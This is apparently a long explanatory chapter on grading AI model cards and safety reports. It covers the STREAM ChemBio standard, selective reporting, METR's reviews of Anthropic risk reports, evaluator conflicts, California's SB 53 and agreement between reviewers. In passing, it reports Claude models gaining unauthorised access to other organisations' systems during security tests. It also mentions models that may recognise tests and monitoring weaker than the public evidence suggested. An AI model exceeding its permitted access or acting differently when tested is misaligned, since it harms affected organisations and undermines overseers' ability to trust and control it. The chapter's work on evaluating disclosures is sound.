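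Stating in advance what result would contradict a claim matters most when a developer uses tests to conclude that a model is safe to release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits.

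STREAM has 28 criteria. They cover the threat a test is meant to address, how it was built and scored, how testers drew out the model's full ability, the model's results, how people do on the same test, and what the developer concluded. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet more than 23. A report gets 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so details found only in a benchmark's original paper don't count.

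One criterion covers which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. A developer gets partial credit for stating whether the test can provide strong evidence either way. For full credit, the developer must give score ranges, justify them, and say whether it chose them before running the test. In the standard's sample answer, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model can't solve laboratory problems like an expert. The test is multiple choice and much easier than helping with real experiments, so a model that fails it is unlikely to manage the harder task. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger, because a model might pass the test and still be unable to help with real experiments.

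Another criterion applies the same idea to the developer's overall conclusion. The report must state what evidence would have changed that conclusion and, for full credit, whether the developer had put this on record beforehand, in public or with a credible outside body. The sample answer lists five conditions and raises the model's risk level if at least three are met. Two of them are that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks and that it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. A reader can count how many conditions were met and check whether the developer followed its own rule.

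Under STREAM, developers can leave out details that might help an attacker if they show those details to an independent body and that body confirms this in the report. STREAM scores only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if its developer describes it well enough for outsiders to see the flaws.

### How three model reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to reports on three leading models from spring 2025. They chose companies whose reports were already among the most detailed.

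| Model | Test | Applicable criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on errors in laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |

Counting criteria that were only partly met is generous. A company that copied the best reporting on each criterion from the three reports would have met 16 of the 23 at least partly, but only eight in full. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusion.

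Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later ran the version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

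All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. For most tests, two researchers scored the report separately before all three discussed it, but only one did the first scoring of Gemini's report. The researchers sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. They accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently.

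The researchers called for similar comparisons of newer models, but no later STREAM scores appear to be public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* makes clear that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests, so readers know the filters didn't lower the model's scores. These details would earn credit under STREAM, but they don't show how either company's full report would score.

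### What would have changed the conclusion

Stein-Perlman had made the same criticism in June 2025, four months before the STREAM comparison. The companies published test results and concluded that their models were safe enough, but mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and on the fourth its score was close to the highest the test could usefully measure. OpenAI didn't say what result would have shown that o3 had reached that point. Google DeepMind gave results on six multiple-choice tests without saying whether it thought Gemini was weaker than experts, or safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic published thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what crossing one would mean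 or which tests its conclusion depended on. Stein-Perlman thought at least two of the thresholds were absurd.

This last complaint exposes a weakness in any rubric that rewards stated thresholds. A MailSort developer who promises "at least 50% accuracy" has made a falsifiable claim, but a poor product could meet it. Similarly, a developer could promise to call a model dangerous only above a score that almost no model could reach. Reviewers should ask for the reason behind a threshold, as STREAM does, and give less credit for one that the model was never likely to cross.

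No identifiable employee of the three companies replied in the post's comments. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that models can score well without being as useful in real life because current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning. The commenter agreed that Anthropic should be more open about its reasoning. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this matters and doubted that test results often change what companies do.

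Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* offers a better defence. It found that public biology benchmarks quickly become too easy and reveal only a limited amount about real danger, but it still considered Anthropic largely justified in switching on stricter precautions, because the results made the danger plausible. If the available tests can't rule out a danger, a company can't honestly name a score that would. But it can say so and explain what other evidence its decision rests on. STREAM gives full credit to a developer who states that a test contributed little to the safety assessment.

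Reed and colleagues take a similar view of companies that prefer to weigh all the evidence together. They suggest that such a company publish a non-binding set of results that would signal a higher risk, and explain why if it later interprets them differently. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so it could do this by publishing them. Anthropic would need to add an explanation of how its separate thresholds combine into a conclusion.

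### Thresholds and safeguards in later reports

Thresholds have become more common in public documents. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against two levels of biological risk from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to precautions for more capable models. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on a personal website, compares several generations of reports and describes thresholds and scorecards as much more explicit in the reports for Claude 4 and Meta's Muse Spark than in the GPT-4 report. A threshold in a policy is a kind of advance commitment, because the company writes it before it has the model's results.

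*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the companies' policies and found that a company that adopted every competitor's best practices would reach only 51%, almost triple the median score. The scores cover much more than thresholds, so they don't show how many policies specify which test result triggers which precaution.

Stein-Perlman's August 2025 follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, describes how companies have also begun to base their safety claims on protections around a model instead of on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. Such claims can be easier to test. xAI reported that its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when users tried to trick it. Stein-Perlman objected that the model doesn't refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin, but conceded that xAI may have meant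 its safeguards to be narrow. The percentages are precise, but an outsider can't tell whether the sarin example contradicts them without knowing which requests xAI counted as harmful.

### Statements that resist testing

Some of the most useful text in a card can't be tested by running the model, such as what the developers don't know, what they intend the model for, and why they accepted certain risks. A rubric that scored such statements zero would encourage developers to delete them.

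Suppose a card contains six factual claims, three of which score 2 (fully testable), and four statements about aims and ethics. If the reviewer divides the three testable claims by all ten statements, the card scores 30%. The developer can raise this to 50% by deleting the four statements about aims and ethics, which would leave readers worse off. If the reviewer divides only by the six factual claims, the card scores 50% whether or not the developer deletes the others. The reviewer then needs separate criteria for those four statements.

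Many stated limits can be tested. "Fails on most emails that mix two languages" is as testable as any claim of success, while "may make mistakes" deserves its score of 0. No result from the model could contradict "We have not tested MailSort on sarcastic emails", although a record of such a test would. A buyer who reads that statement knows exactly what to try first, so a reviewer should credit it as a clearly stated gap. STREAM similarly gives full credit to developers who explain in detail why they have no human scores for comparison.

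Intended uses are instructions more than predictions, so a reviewer can ask whether a reader could tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. "Not for refusing repairs" passes this test, while "use responsibly" does not. A reviewer can also look for conduct that conflicts with the stated intention, such as advertising RepairSort as a way to turn tenants down.

Ethical reasoning usually mixes facts with value judgements. RepairSort's card explains that staff read every request because a missed gas leak could kill someone. If an inspector found a pile of unread requests, that would disprove the claim that staff read them all. No inspection could show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but a reviewer can check that the text names a particular harm and the decision it led to. STREAM asks developers to describe any notable disagreement over judgements and how they dealt with it, or to state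 that there was none.

Claims about broad abilities such as "reasoning" are harder to score. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. It advises readers to check whether what a developer tested matches what it claims. Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It doesn't establish "graduate-level reasoning", which would also require evidence from outside science, such as logic puzzles or philosophy.

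A reviewer can give the narrow claim a 2 if the card has the necessary details. The broad claim should get a 0 unless the developer names evidence that would count against it, such as poor results on those other kinds of problem. Naming that evidence would raise the score only to 1, because people could still disagree about how poor the results would have to be.

Treating aims separately from factual claims creates a loophole. A developer could rewrite "high accuracy on customer emails" as "we aim for high accuracy on customer emails" so that it no longer counts as a factual claim. Reviewers can close the loophole by making the rule depend on the field. If a section for test results gives only an aim, the reviewer should mark the result as missing.

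## Scoring honesty

To score honesty, a reviewer needs evidence of what a document's authors knew, and the kind of evidence depends on how the document fails.

### Four failures and the evidence for each

In Eastmere's test, RepairSort missed 36 of 400 urgent repair requests, including 20 of the 80 that were under ten words long. A card for the tool could misinform readers in four ways.

| Failure | Example | What a grader needs besides the card |
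|---|---|---|
| A false statement | "Missed 8 of 400 urgent requests." | The model and the test requests, or the saved results |
| A true but misleading statement | "Catches 95% of urgent requests of ten words or more", with no figure for shorter ones | The results left out, and evidence of what readers conclude without them |
| An omission of something known | Nothing about the requests in capital letters that staff saw the tool miss | Internal records such as test logs and complaints, with dates |
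| Confidence beyond the evidence | "Will miss about 9% of urgent requests in any town." | The evidence behind the claim, including how much there is and where it came from |

The 95% figure is correct, because the tool missed 16 of the 320 longer requests. But a manager whose tenants mostly send text messages would expect about 5 misses in 100 and get about 25.

Overconfidence is the easiest of these failures to detect from the card alone, if it describes the evidence. A test on 400 requests from one town can't support a claim about every town. Even within Eastmere, the 25% miss rate for short requests comes from only 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 35%.

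Dishonesty is also harder to find than error, because a rerun can't show what the author knew. Omissions raise the same problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. The company said its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of relevant ones, which it found in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

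On this account, the July statement was incomplete, but Anthropic did not leave out anything it knew. If the company had already known about the fourth incident and kept quiet, the statement could have had the same wording. A grader would need dated records of the searches to tell the difference.

### The best of ten runs

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published number is real. Suppose the developer of MailSort, the invented email-sorting tool, trains it ten times, changing only the random starting values. All ten versions are equally good and would send 84% of emails to the right department in the long run. The developer tests each version on a different set of 400 emails. Luck makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the highest score:

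expected best score = 84 + 1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 86.8%

The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 0.56 for two runs, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred, so the first few extra runs inflate the score most.

The developer did obtain the published 87%. The claim can also earn full marks for falsifiability, because anyone who reruns that version on the same 400 emails will get 87% again. On new emails the score will tend to fall back to 84%, but a single retest probably won't expose the selection. With 400 emails in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. It would also be too small to trigger the divergence flags in Evaluation Cards.

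To detect the selection, a grader needs a list of all the runs. The developer could also remove the problem by writing "87% in the best of ten tests, 84% on average". Choosing the best version is not a fault in itself. If the developer then tests it on emails that played no part in the choice, the new score will not be inflated.

### Retesting 500 sentiment models

When a model's files are public, outsiders can check some claims without the developer's records. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tried this with sentiment models, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. They took the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 such models on Hugging Face. Four people read every model card and marked each of 39 elements as fully documented, partly documented or missing. The researchers also ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial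 news.

They then compared their results with the F1 scores in the cards. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of texts given the label that deserve it) with recall (the share of texts deserving the label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average over the three labels ranges from 0 to 1. About 60% of the models had no score in their cards, and Kadasi and colleagues excluded others that used a different measure or failed to run. Of the models they could compare, about 88% scored lower than their cards indicated. The researchers conclude that 88% of authors overstated their models' performance.

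The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Almost none of the cards specified the test data, so the researchers couldn't repeat the developers' tests and used datasets from similar fields instead. A developer can honestly report 0.85 on hotel reviews for a model that scores 0.60 on tweets. Some of the mismatches were larger. One popular model that the study cites for its poor results is a German model, which ranked 266th on a set of English tweets. Also, 23% of the 500 models had ambiguous labels, such as numbers without a key, so a tester who guesses wrongly which number means "positive" will get a terrible score from a good model.

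The researchers tested the models on the complete datasets, including the portions meant for training, which probably made the models look better than they were. About 55 of the 500 models were known to have trained on one of the three datasets and may already have seen many of the right answers.

Kadasi and colleagues also built a new test from 1,000 comments, mostly political, in Reddit forums about ten Asian countries. The F1 scores reported in the cards averaged 0.74, while those measured on the Reddit comments averaged 0.41. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three labels were equally common, as the researchers intended. The two averages may not cover the same models, because most cards had no score. The comments were also hard to label. The four students who labeled them had an agreement of 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers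 suggest that slang, sarcasm and an unfamiliar style explain much of the drop in scores.

Buyers can still learn from these results that a score in a card may be a poor guide to how the model will do on different text. To count false statements, researchers would have to rerun each model on the developer's own test set, where a gap between the reported score and the new one would point to an error or a lie. If the gap appears only on new data, the card is at fault if its author implied that the score would hold more widely.

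Models with fuller cards did not perform much better. Kadasi and colleagues ranked models by the share of card elements that were fully documented and by F1. The correlation between the two rankings never exceeded 0.23, so one accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in the other. Full documentation correlated much more strongly with downloads, at 0.62. Developers may put more effort into documenting popular models, or full cards may attract users. Neither correlation measures honesty, since a developer who thoroughly documents a weak model is being honest about it.

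### Checking licences, base models and training data

Other fields in a card can also be compared with the model's files or with related cards. A program can check the stated licence against the licence file stored with the model and against the terms of any parent model. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models often had more permissive licences than their parents, in many cases contrary to the parent's terms. Some developers may have just picked a familiar licence from a menu, but a company that relies on the card could still use the model in a way the original owner forbids.

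A tester can also check a card's claim about its base model. The settings file usually gives the number and size of the model's layers, which should match those of the named base model unless the developer changed the design. The tester can also compare the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because light retraining usually leaves them close to the base model's. A mismatch can have an innocent cause. For example, the Whisper paper and settings file differed because they described different versions of the model.

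Training data is harder to check, because a model's files don't include it. A model that can reproduce a long and unusual passage was almost certainly trained on it, but failing to reproduce one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models don't retain most of the exact wording in their training data. Dataset cards are easier to check, because the files are the dataset. A program can count the records, identify the languages and look for duplicates. But even if the card matches the files perfectly, the people in the data may not have given their consent, and the creators may have known of errors they didn't mention.

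### What reviewers with private access found

To find a deliberate omission, a reviewer usually needs to see material the developer withheld. METR has seen such material for several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section concerns models that act against their developers' intentions. Like Anthropic, the reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

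A grader with only the public text could have applied a rubric perfectly and still rated the monitoring too highly. The grader could also have reached the right overall conclusion but given the safeguards too much credit for it, which matters to a reader who wants to know whether the conclusion will still hold for a more capable model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) withheld the examples, but it has a section on the scope of its redactions (passages removed before publication). Readers could therefore tell that the public version was incomplete, but not whether the missing material would make them more or less worried.

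Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could compare that report with what Anthropic published, but would have struggled to find anything missing from both. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

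METR had wider access for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A statement can be defensible and still leave the wrong impression. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report that its research was significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that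 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not clearly false. But it left out the company's doubt, and readers could reasonably have concluded that the factor was well short of two. A text-only grader might have praised the sentence because it contains a number and measurements could refute it. The private version is less definite but more honest about the uncertainty.

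In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. In a review published that May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though it may still have been true.

To judge whether an argument justifies its confidence, a grader needs to know how its pieces of evidence relate to one another. In the August report, Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, widespread flaw in their goals that the company hasn't noticed. It supports this with four narrower claims, two of which conclude only that such a flaw is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest findings can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of a hidden flaw, and each of four independent findings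 is half as likely to appear with the flaw as without it. Together, the findings reduce that chance to about 1.5%.

| How the findings relate | Effect on the odds | Chance of a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All four are independent | Halved four times, from 1:4 to 1:64 | About 1.5% |
| All four depend on the same test | Halved once, from 1:4 to 1:8 | About 11% |

These numbers are invented, but the problem is relevant to Anthropic's report. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, several findings could be wrong for the same reason. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although they agreed the risk was probably low.

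Reviewers can also tell readers how much of a verdict depends on secret evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) lists public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can see which parts they could check themselves.

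Such statements are less reassuring when the redactions matter. According to Brinsa, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Evaluators' own conflicts of interest

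Readers who rely on an evaluator's judgment need to know who chose the evaluator, who paid and what access the developer allowed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for this information and used it to score 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025. A report got 2 for covering a topic comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for omitting it.

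The 20 reports averaged 1.30 for limitations and 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested. They averaged only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid. Seventeen reports got a 0 for integrity, and none got a 2.

The individual scores are more worrying than the average. The three reports that scored 1 for integrity came from developers writing about their own models, where readers can already see the conflict of interest. All seven reports by outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and government safety institutes) scored 0. Readers couldn't tell from those reports whether the evaluators had conflicts.

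Staufer and colleagues scored what reports disclosed, not how well the evaluators had done their work. A report could earn full marks for review by stating, with a justification, that nobody had reviewed it. This rewards authors for admitting a weakness, but a grader can't tell from the text whether the admission is complete.

METR's more recent reports include some of the missing information. Its summary for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, reproduced by METR (2026), comes with a note that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR also explains that it relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. A reader can therefore treat the summary mainly as an outside interpretation of Anthropic's own evidence.

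Disclosure can also give critics material. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants.

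These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR has published conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic. A rubric shouldn't penalise an evaluator for disclosing a conflict, because another evaluator with the same ties could then score better by not disclosing them.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 makes some kinds of dishonesty in these documents illegal. According to the text in AGORA, it bans developers of frontier models from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It also bans frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

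The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The danger must be foreseeable, and the model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The ban would not cover a false accuracy figure for MailSort or most false claims about bias, though more general laws against deception might apply.

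A developer can use the exemption only if its statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who sincerely calls a model safe without looking at alarming test results might not meet the first condition, and one who privately disbelieves a plausible claim would not meet the second. An investigator would need emails, test results and testimony to establish either failure, because the published sentence could be the same in both cases.

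According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added this exception by amendment. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved risk assessments for models used only inside a company out of public view. The state's emergency services office receives confidential summaries instead.

The bans explicitly cover false and misleading statements, but not omissions or overconfidence. Leaving out a known danger could make the rest of a document misleading, and claiming too much certainty could be unreasonable, but a court would have to decide whether the bans apply in either case. Developers may redact the documents the law requires to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information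 for five years. An investigator could then compare the published document with the full version, much as METR compared Anthropic's public and private reports.

### Counting admitted failures

Most graders will never have private records, so they may try to score candour from the text, for example by counting the failures that authors admit. Anthropic's August risk report would score well by this method. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses several of the company's admissions, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

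Admissions like these are valuable to readers, but their number is a poor measure of honesty. A better measure would be:

disclosure rate = serious failures in the document ÷ serious failures its authors knew about

Suppose three developers publish cards for similar tools.

| Developer | Serious failures known | Failures in the card | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests thoroughly and reports everything | 6 | 6 | 100% |
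| Tests thoroughly and hides the worst | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Hardly tests and reports everything | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A count of disclosed failures ranks the second developer level with the first and well above the third. The disclosure rate separates the first two, but a grader can't calculate it from the card because the number of known failures is in the developer's records. The rate also gives full marks to the third developer, who is honest but knows too little about the tool to inform anyone, so graders need to score the testing separately.

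Counting admitted weaknesses is also easy to exploit. A developer can split one problem into five, or ask a language model for ten plausible weaknesses of an email sorter. Anyone could write "Accuracy may fall on sarcastic messages" without running a test, even though it sounds candid. Like the stock warning about bias, it is evidence of candour only if candid developers are more likely than others to write it.

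Admissions that could hurt the developer are harder to dismiss. Few developers would invent the sentence "In March, the tool marked a gas leak as routine, and staff found it two days later", because it could drive buyers away. Its details also give an investigator something to check. Even so, a developer might admit one embarrassing failure so that readers won't suspect the card of omitting a worse one. If hubs began to rank cards by their admissions, developers would also gain more from admitting failures, and graders would have less reason to treat admissions as a sign of honesty.

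Text alone can reveal some problems. If a card lists 36 misses in 400 requests in one section and a 97% catch rate in another, at least one figure is wrong, because 36 misses make the catch rate 91%. A grader can also compare versions of a card and ask why a known weakness disappeared without a new test. But passing both checks is weak evidence of honesty, because a careful liar can keep the figures consistent. A text-only grader should therefore record "no contradiction found" instead of "honest", and mark omissions as unchecked.

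A hub that wanted stronger evidence could choose a few cards at random and ask their developers for the original test logs. Developers could forge logs too, but the forgeries would have to match the card, the model's files and the dates of each test. If MailSort's developers sent all their genuine logs, the hub would see that they ran ten tests, although the card gives a single score.

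## How far human reviewers agree

A score for specificity, falsifiability or honesty is of little use if a second reviewer would give a different one. Several teams have measured agreement on model cards, dataset papers and company disclosures. Most of their figures look fairly high, but the teams asked different kinds of questions, used different statistics and sometimes let reviewers change their scores after seeing each other's.

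### From quality to coverage

Bhat and colleagues stopped grading quality because their raters disagreed too often. They switched to yes-or-no questions, which took several rounds of revision. When the team tested a revised version on 15 cards, the kappa was 0.59. They then reworded the three questions that had caused the most disagreement, which concerned the inputs a model is meant for and the data behind it. On another 15 cards, the kappa for those three questions was 0.73.

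The rise from 0.59 to 0.73 compares all 22 questions with only the three that were rewritten. Those three had been the worst, so they probably started below 0.59 and improved by more than the two figures suggest. Some of the improvement may be luck, because questions that do unusually badly on one set of cards tend to do better on the next, even if nobody rewrites them. The test was also small, with only 45 judgements (three questions on 15 cards). If two people rated the cards and "yes" and "no" were equally common, a kappa of 0.73 means they agreed on 39 of the 45, and agreeing on two fewer would have lowered it to 0.64.

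Other teams have also found that people disagree about whether a document contains something. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined what machine learning papers report about their human-labelled training data. The raters all agreed on whether a paper linked to its dataset in 82.1% of cases in the first round and 86.0% in the second. The figures were 79.2% and 83.5% for whether a paper reported agreement between its own labellers. Whether a paper links to its dataset seems about as factual as a rubric question can be, yet the raters still differed on roughly one paper in seven in the second round. The researchers attributed this partly to the papers, because many of the concepts have different meanings in different academic disciplines.

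Agreement can be much higher. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Empiricism and Norms of Reporting* (2021), which covers research on computing education, two people rated each of 50 papers, and kappa was above 0.8 on every rubric item. The researchers decided that most of the rubric needed only one rater per paper from then on. Using one rater saves a lot of work, as it did for Bhat and colleagues, whose final ratings all came from one author. But nobody can then detect a rater who gradually becomes stricter or more careless.

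### When nearly every answer is the same

Agreement percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. Two reviewers who disagree on ten of 100 fields agree 90% of the time, whether about half the fields contain text or nearly all do.

| | Half the fields filled | Most fields filled |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers say "filled" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "empty" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
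| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second set, each reviewer marks 90 fields as filled, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Whether agreement of 0.44 is a problem depends on what the scores are for. The two reviewers agreed that five fields were empty and disagreed about another ten, so a hub that wanted to send authors a list of their empty fields would get quite different lists from them. The disagreement wouldn't affect a hub that only wanted the overall fill rate, because both reviewers put it at 90%.

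The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows why it is useful to report both percent agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For the 2023 edition, two researchers independently scored ten companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each indicator a company satisfied. Stanford CRFM reports that they agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, with a kappa of 0.67. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. If the companies had earned 90% of the points instead of 37%, chance agreement would have been higher, and the same 85.2% would have meant a kappa of only 0.18.

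Later editions give only the percentage of scores on which the scorers agreed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports 85.3% of 1,400 scores, and Wan and colleagues report 89.4% of 1,300 for 2025. Kappa for 2025 can be roughly estimated from the average score, which was about 31 out of 100 before companies responded to it. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree by chance on about 57% of scores, which gives a kappa of about 0.75.

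Stanford CRFM attributes most of the 2023 disagreements to one scorer missing relevant information or to scorers interpreting an indicator's finer details differently. After the scorers resolved these disagreements, eight companies together contested about 70 scores and gained about ten points. Most of the agreed scores therefore stood despite challenges from companies with a strong incentive to find mistakes, although the Index's own researchers decided which challenges succeeded.

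### Grades on a scale

Yang and colleagues had five doctoral students grade the quality of dataset cards from 0 to 5. On the 30 cards the team used to test agreement, the intraclass correlation was 0.76.

The paper does not specify which version of the statistic this is, and the choice makes a large difference. Besides the treatment of constant differences between graders, versions differ in whether they describe one grader's scores or the average of several. Averages are steadier because individual quirks partly cancel out:

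reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the reliability of one grader. If 0.76 is the reliability of a single student's scores, the average of all five would have a reliability of about 0.94. If 0.76 is the reliability of the five-student average, a single student's scores would have a reliability of only about 0.39. It is also unclear whether all five students graded every card in the main sample of 150. If each card had one grader, readers would need the single-grader figure to know how far to trust each card's score.

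Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, built a 19-element rubric using ideas from data curation, the work that archivists and librarians do to keep data usable and trustworthy. Three reviewers applied it to the documentation of 25 datasets published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. They graded each element pass or fail on a minimum standard, and then "none", "partial" or "full" on a standard of excellence.

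The intraclass correlation for the average of three reviewers ranged from 0.45 for one dataset to 0.89 for another. For a single reviewer, these figures would be about 0.21 and 0.73.

In two cases, the reviewers' scores for the same document spanned the whole excellence scale. One of these disagreements was over "reliability". Archivists consider data reliable when it is "capable of standing for the facts to which it attests", while engineers usually mean that something keeps working. One reviewer gave a "full" because the dataset had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan, another gave a "partial" for the maintenance section, and the third gave a "none" because the document didn't discuss reliability in the archivist's sense. A better definition of the term could settle this disagreement.

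The other case concerned ethics. All three reviewers read the same discussion of possible harms. One found it satisfactory, one thought it typical but expected more, and one thought it insufficient. A definition would help less here, because the reviewers understood the text in much the same way but disagreed about how much an author should say about harms.

### Scores that reviewers revise or check together

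Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, then applied an updated version with 18 elements to 30 more datasets. Four reviewers split the datasets, with two scoring each one. The median intraclass correlation per dataset was 0.90, just above the highest value for any dataset in the first study.

However, the reviewers could read each other's evaluations, discuss differences and update their scores, and the 0.90 seems to be based on the updated scores. Discussion is a sensible way to catch a passage that one person missed, but scores updated after it don't show how closely the reviewers would have agreed working alone. A hub that plans to use one reviewer per card needs to know that earlier level of agreement.

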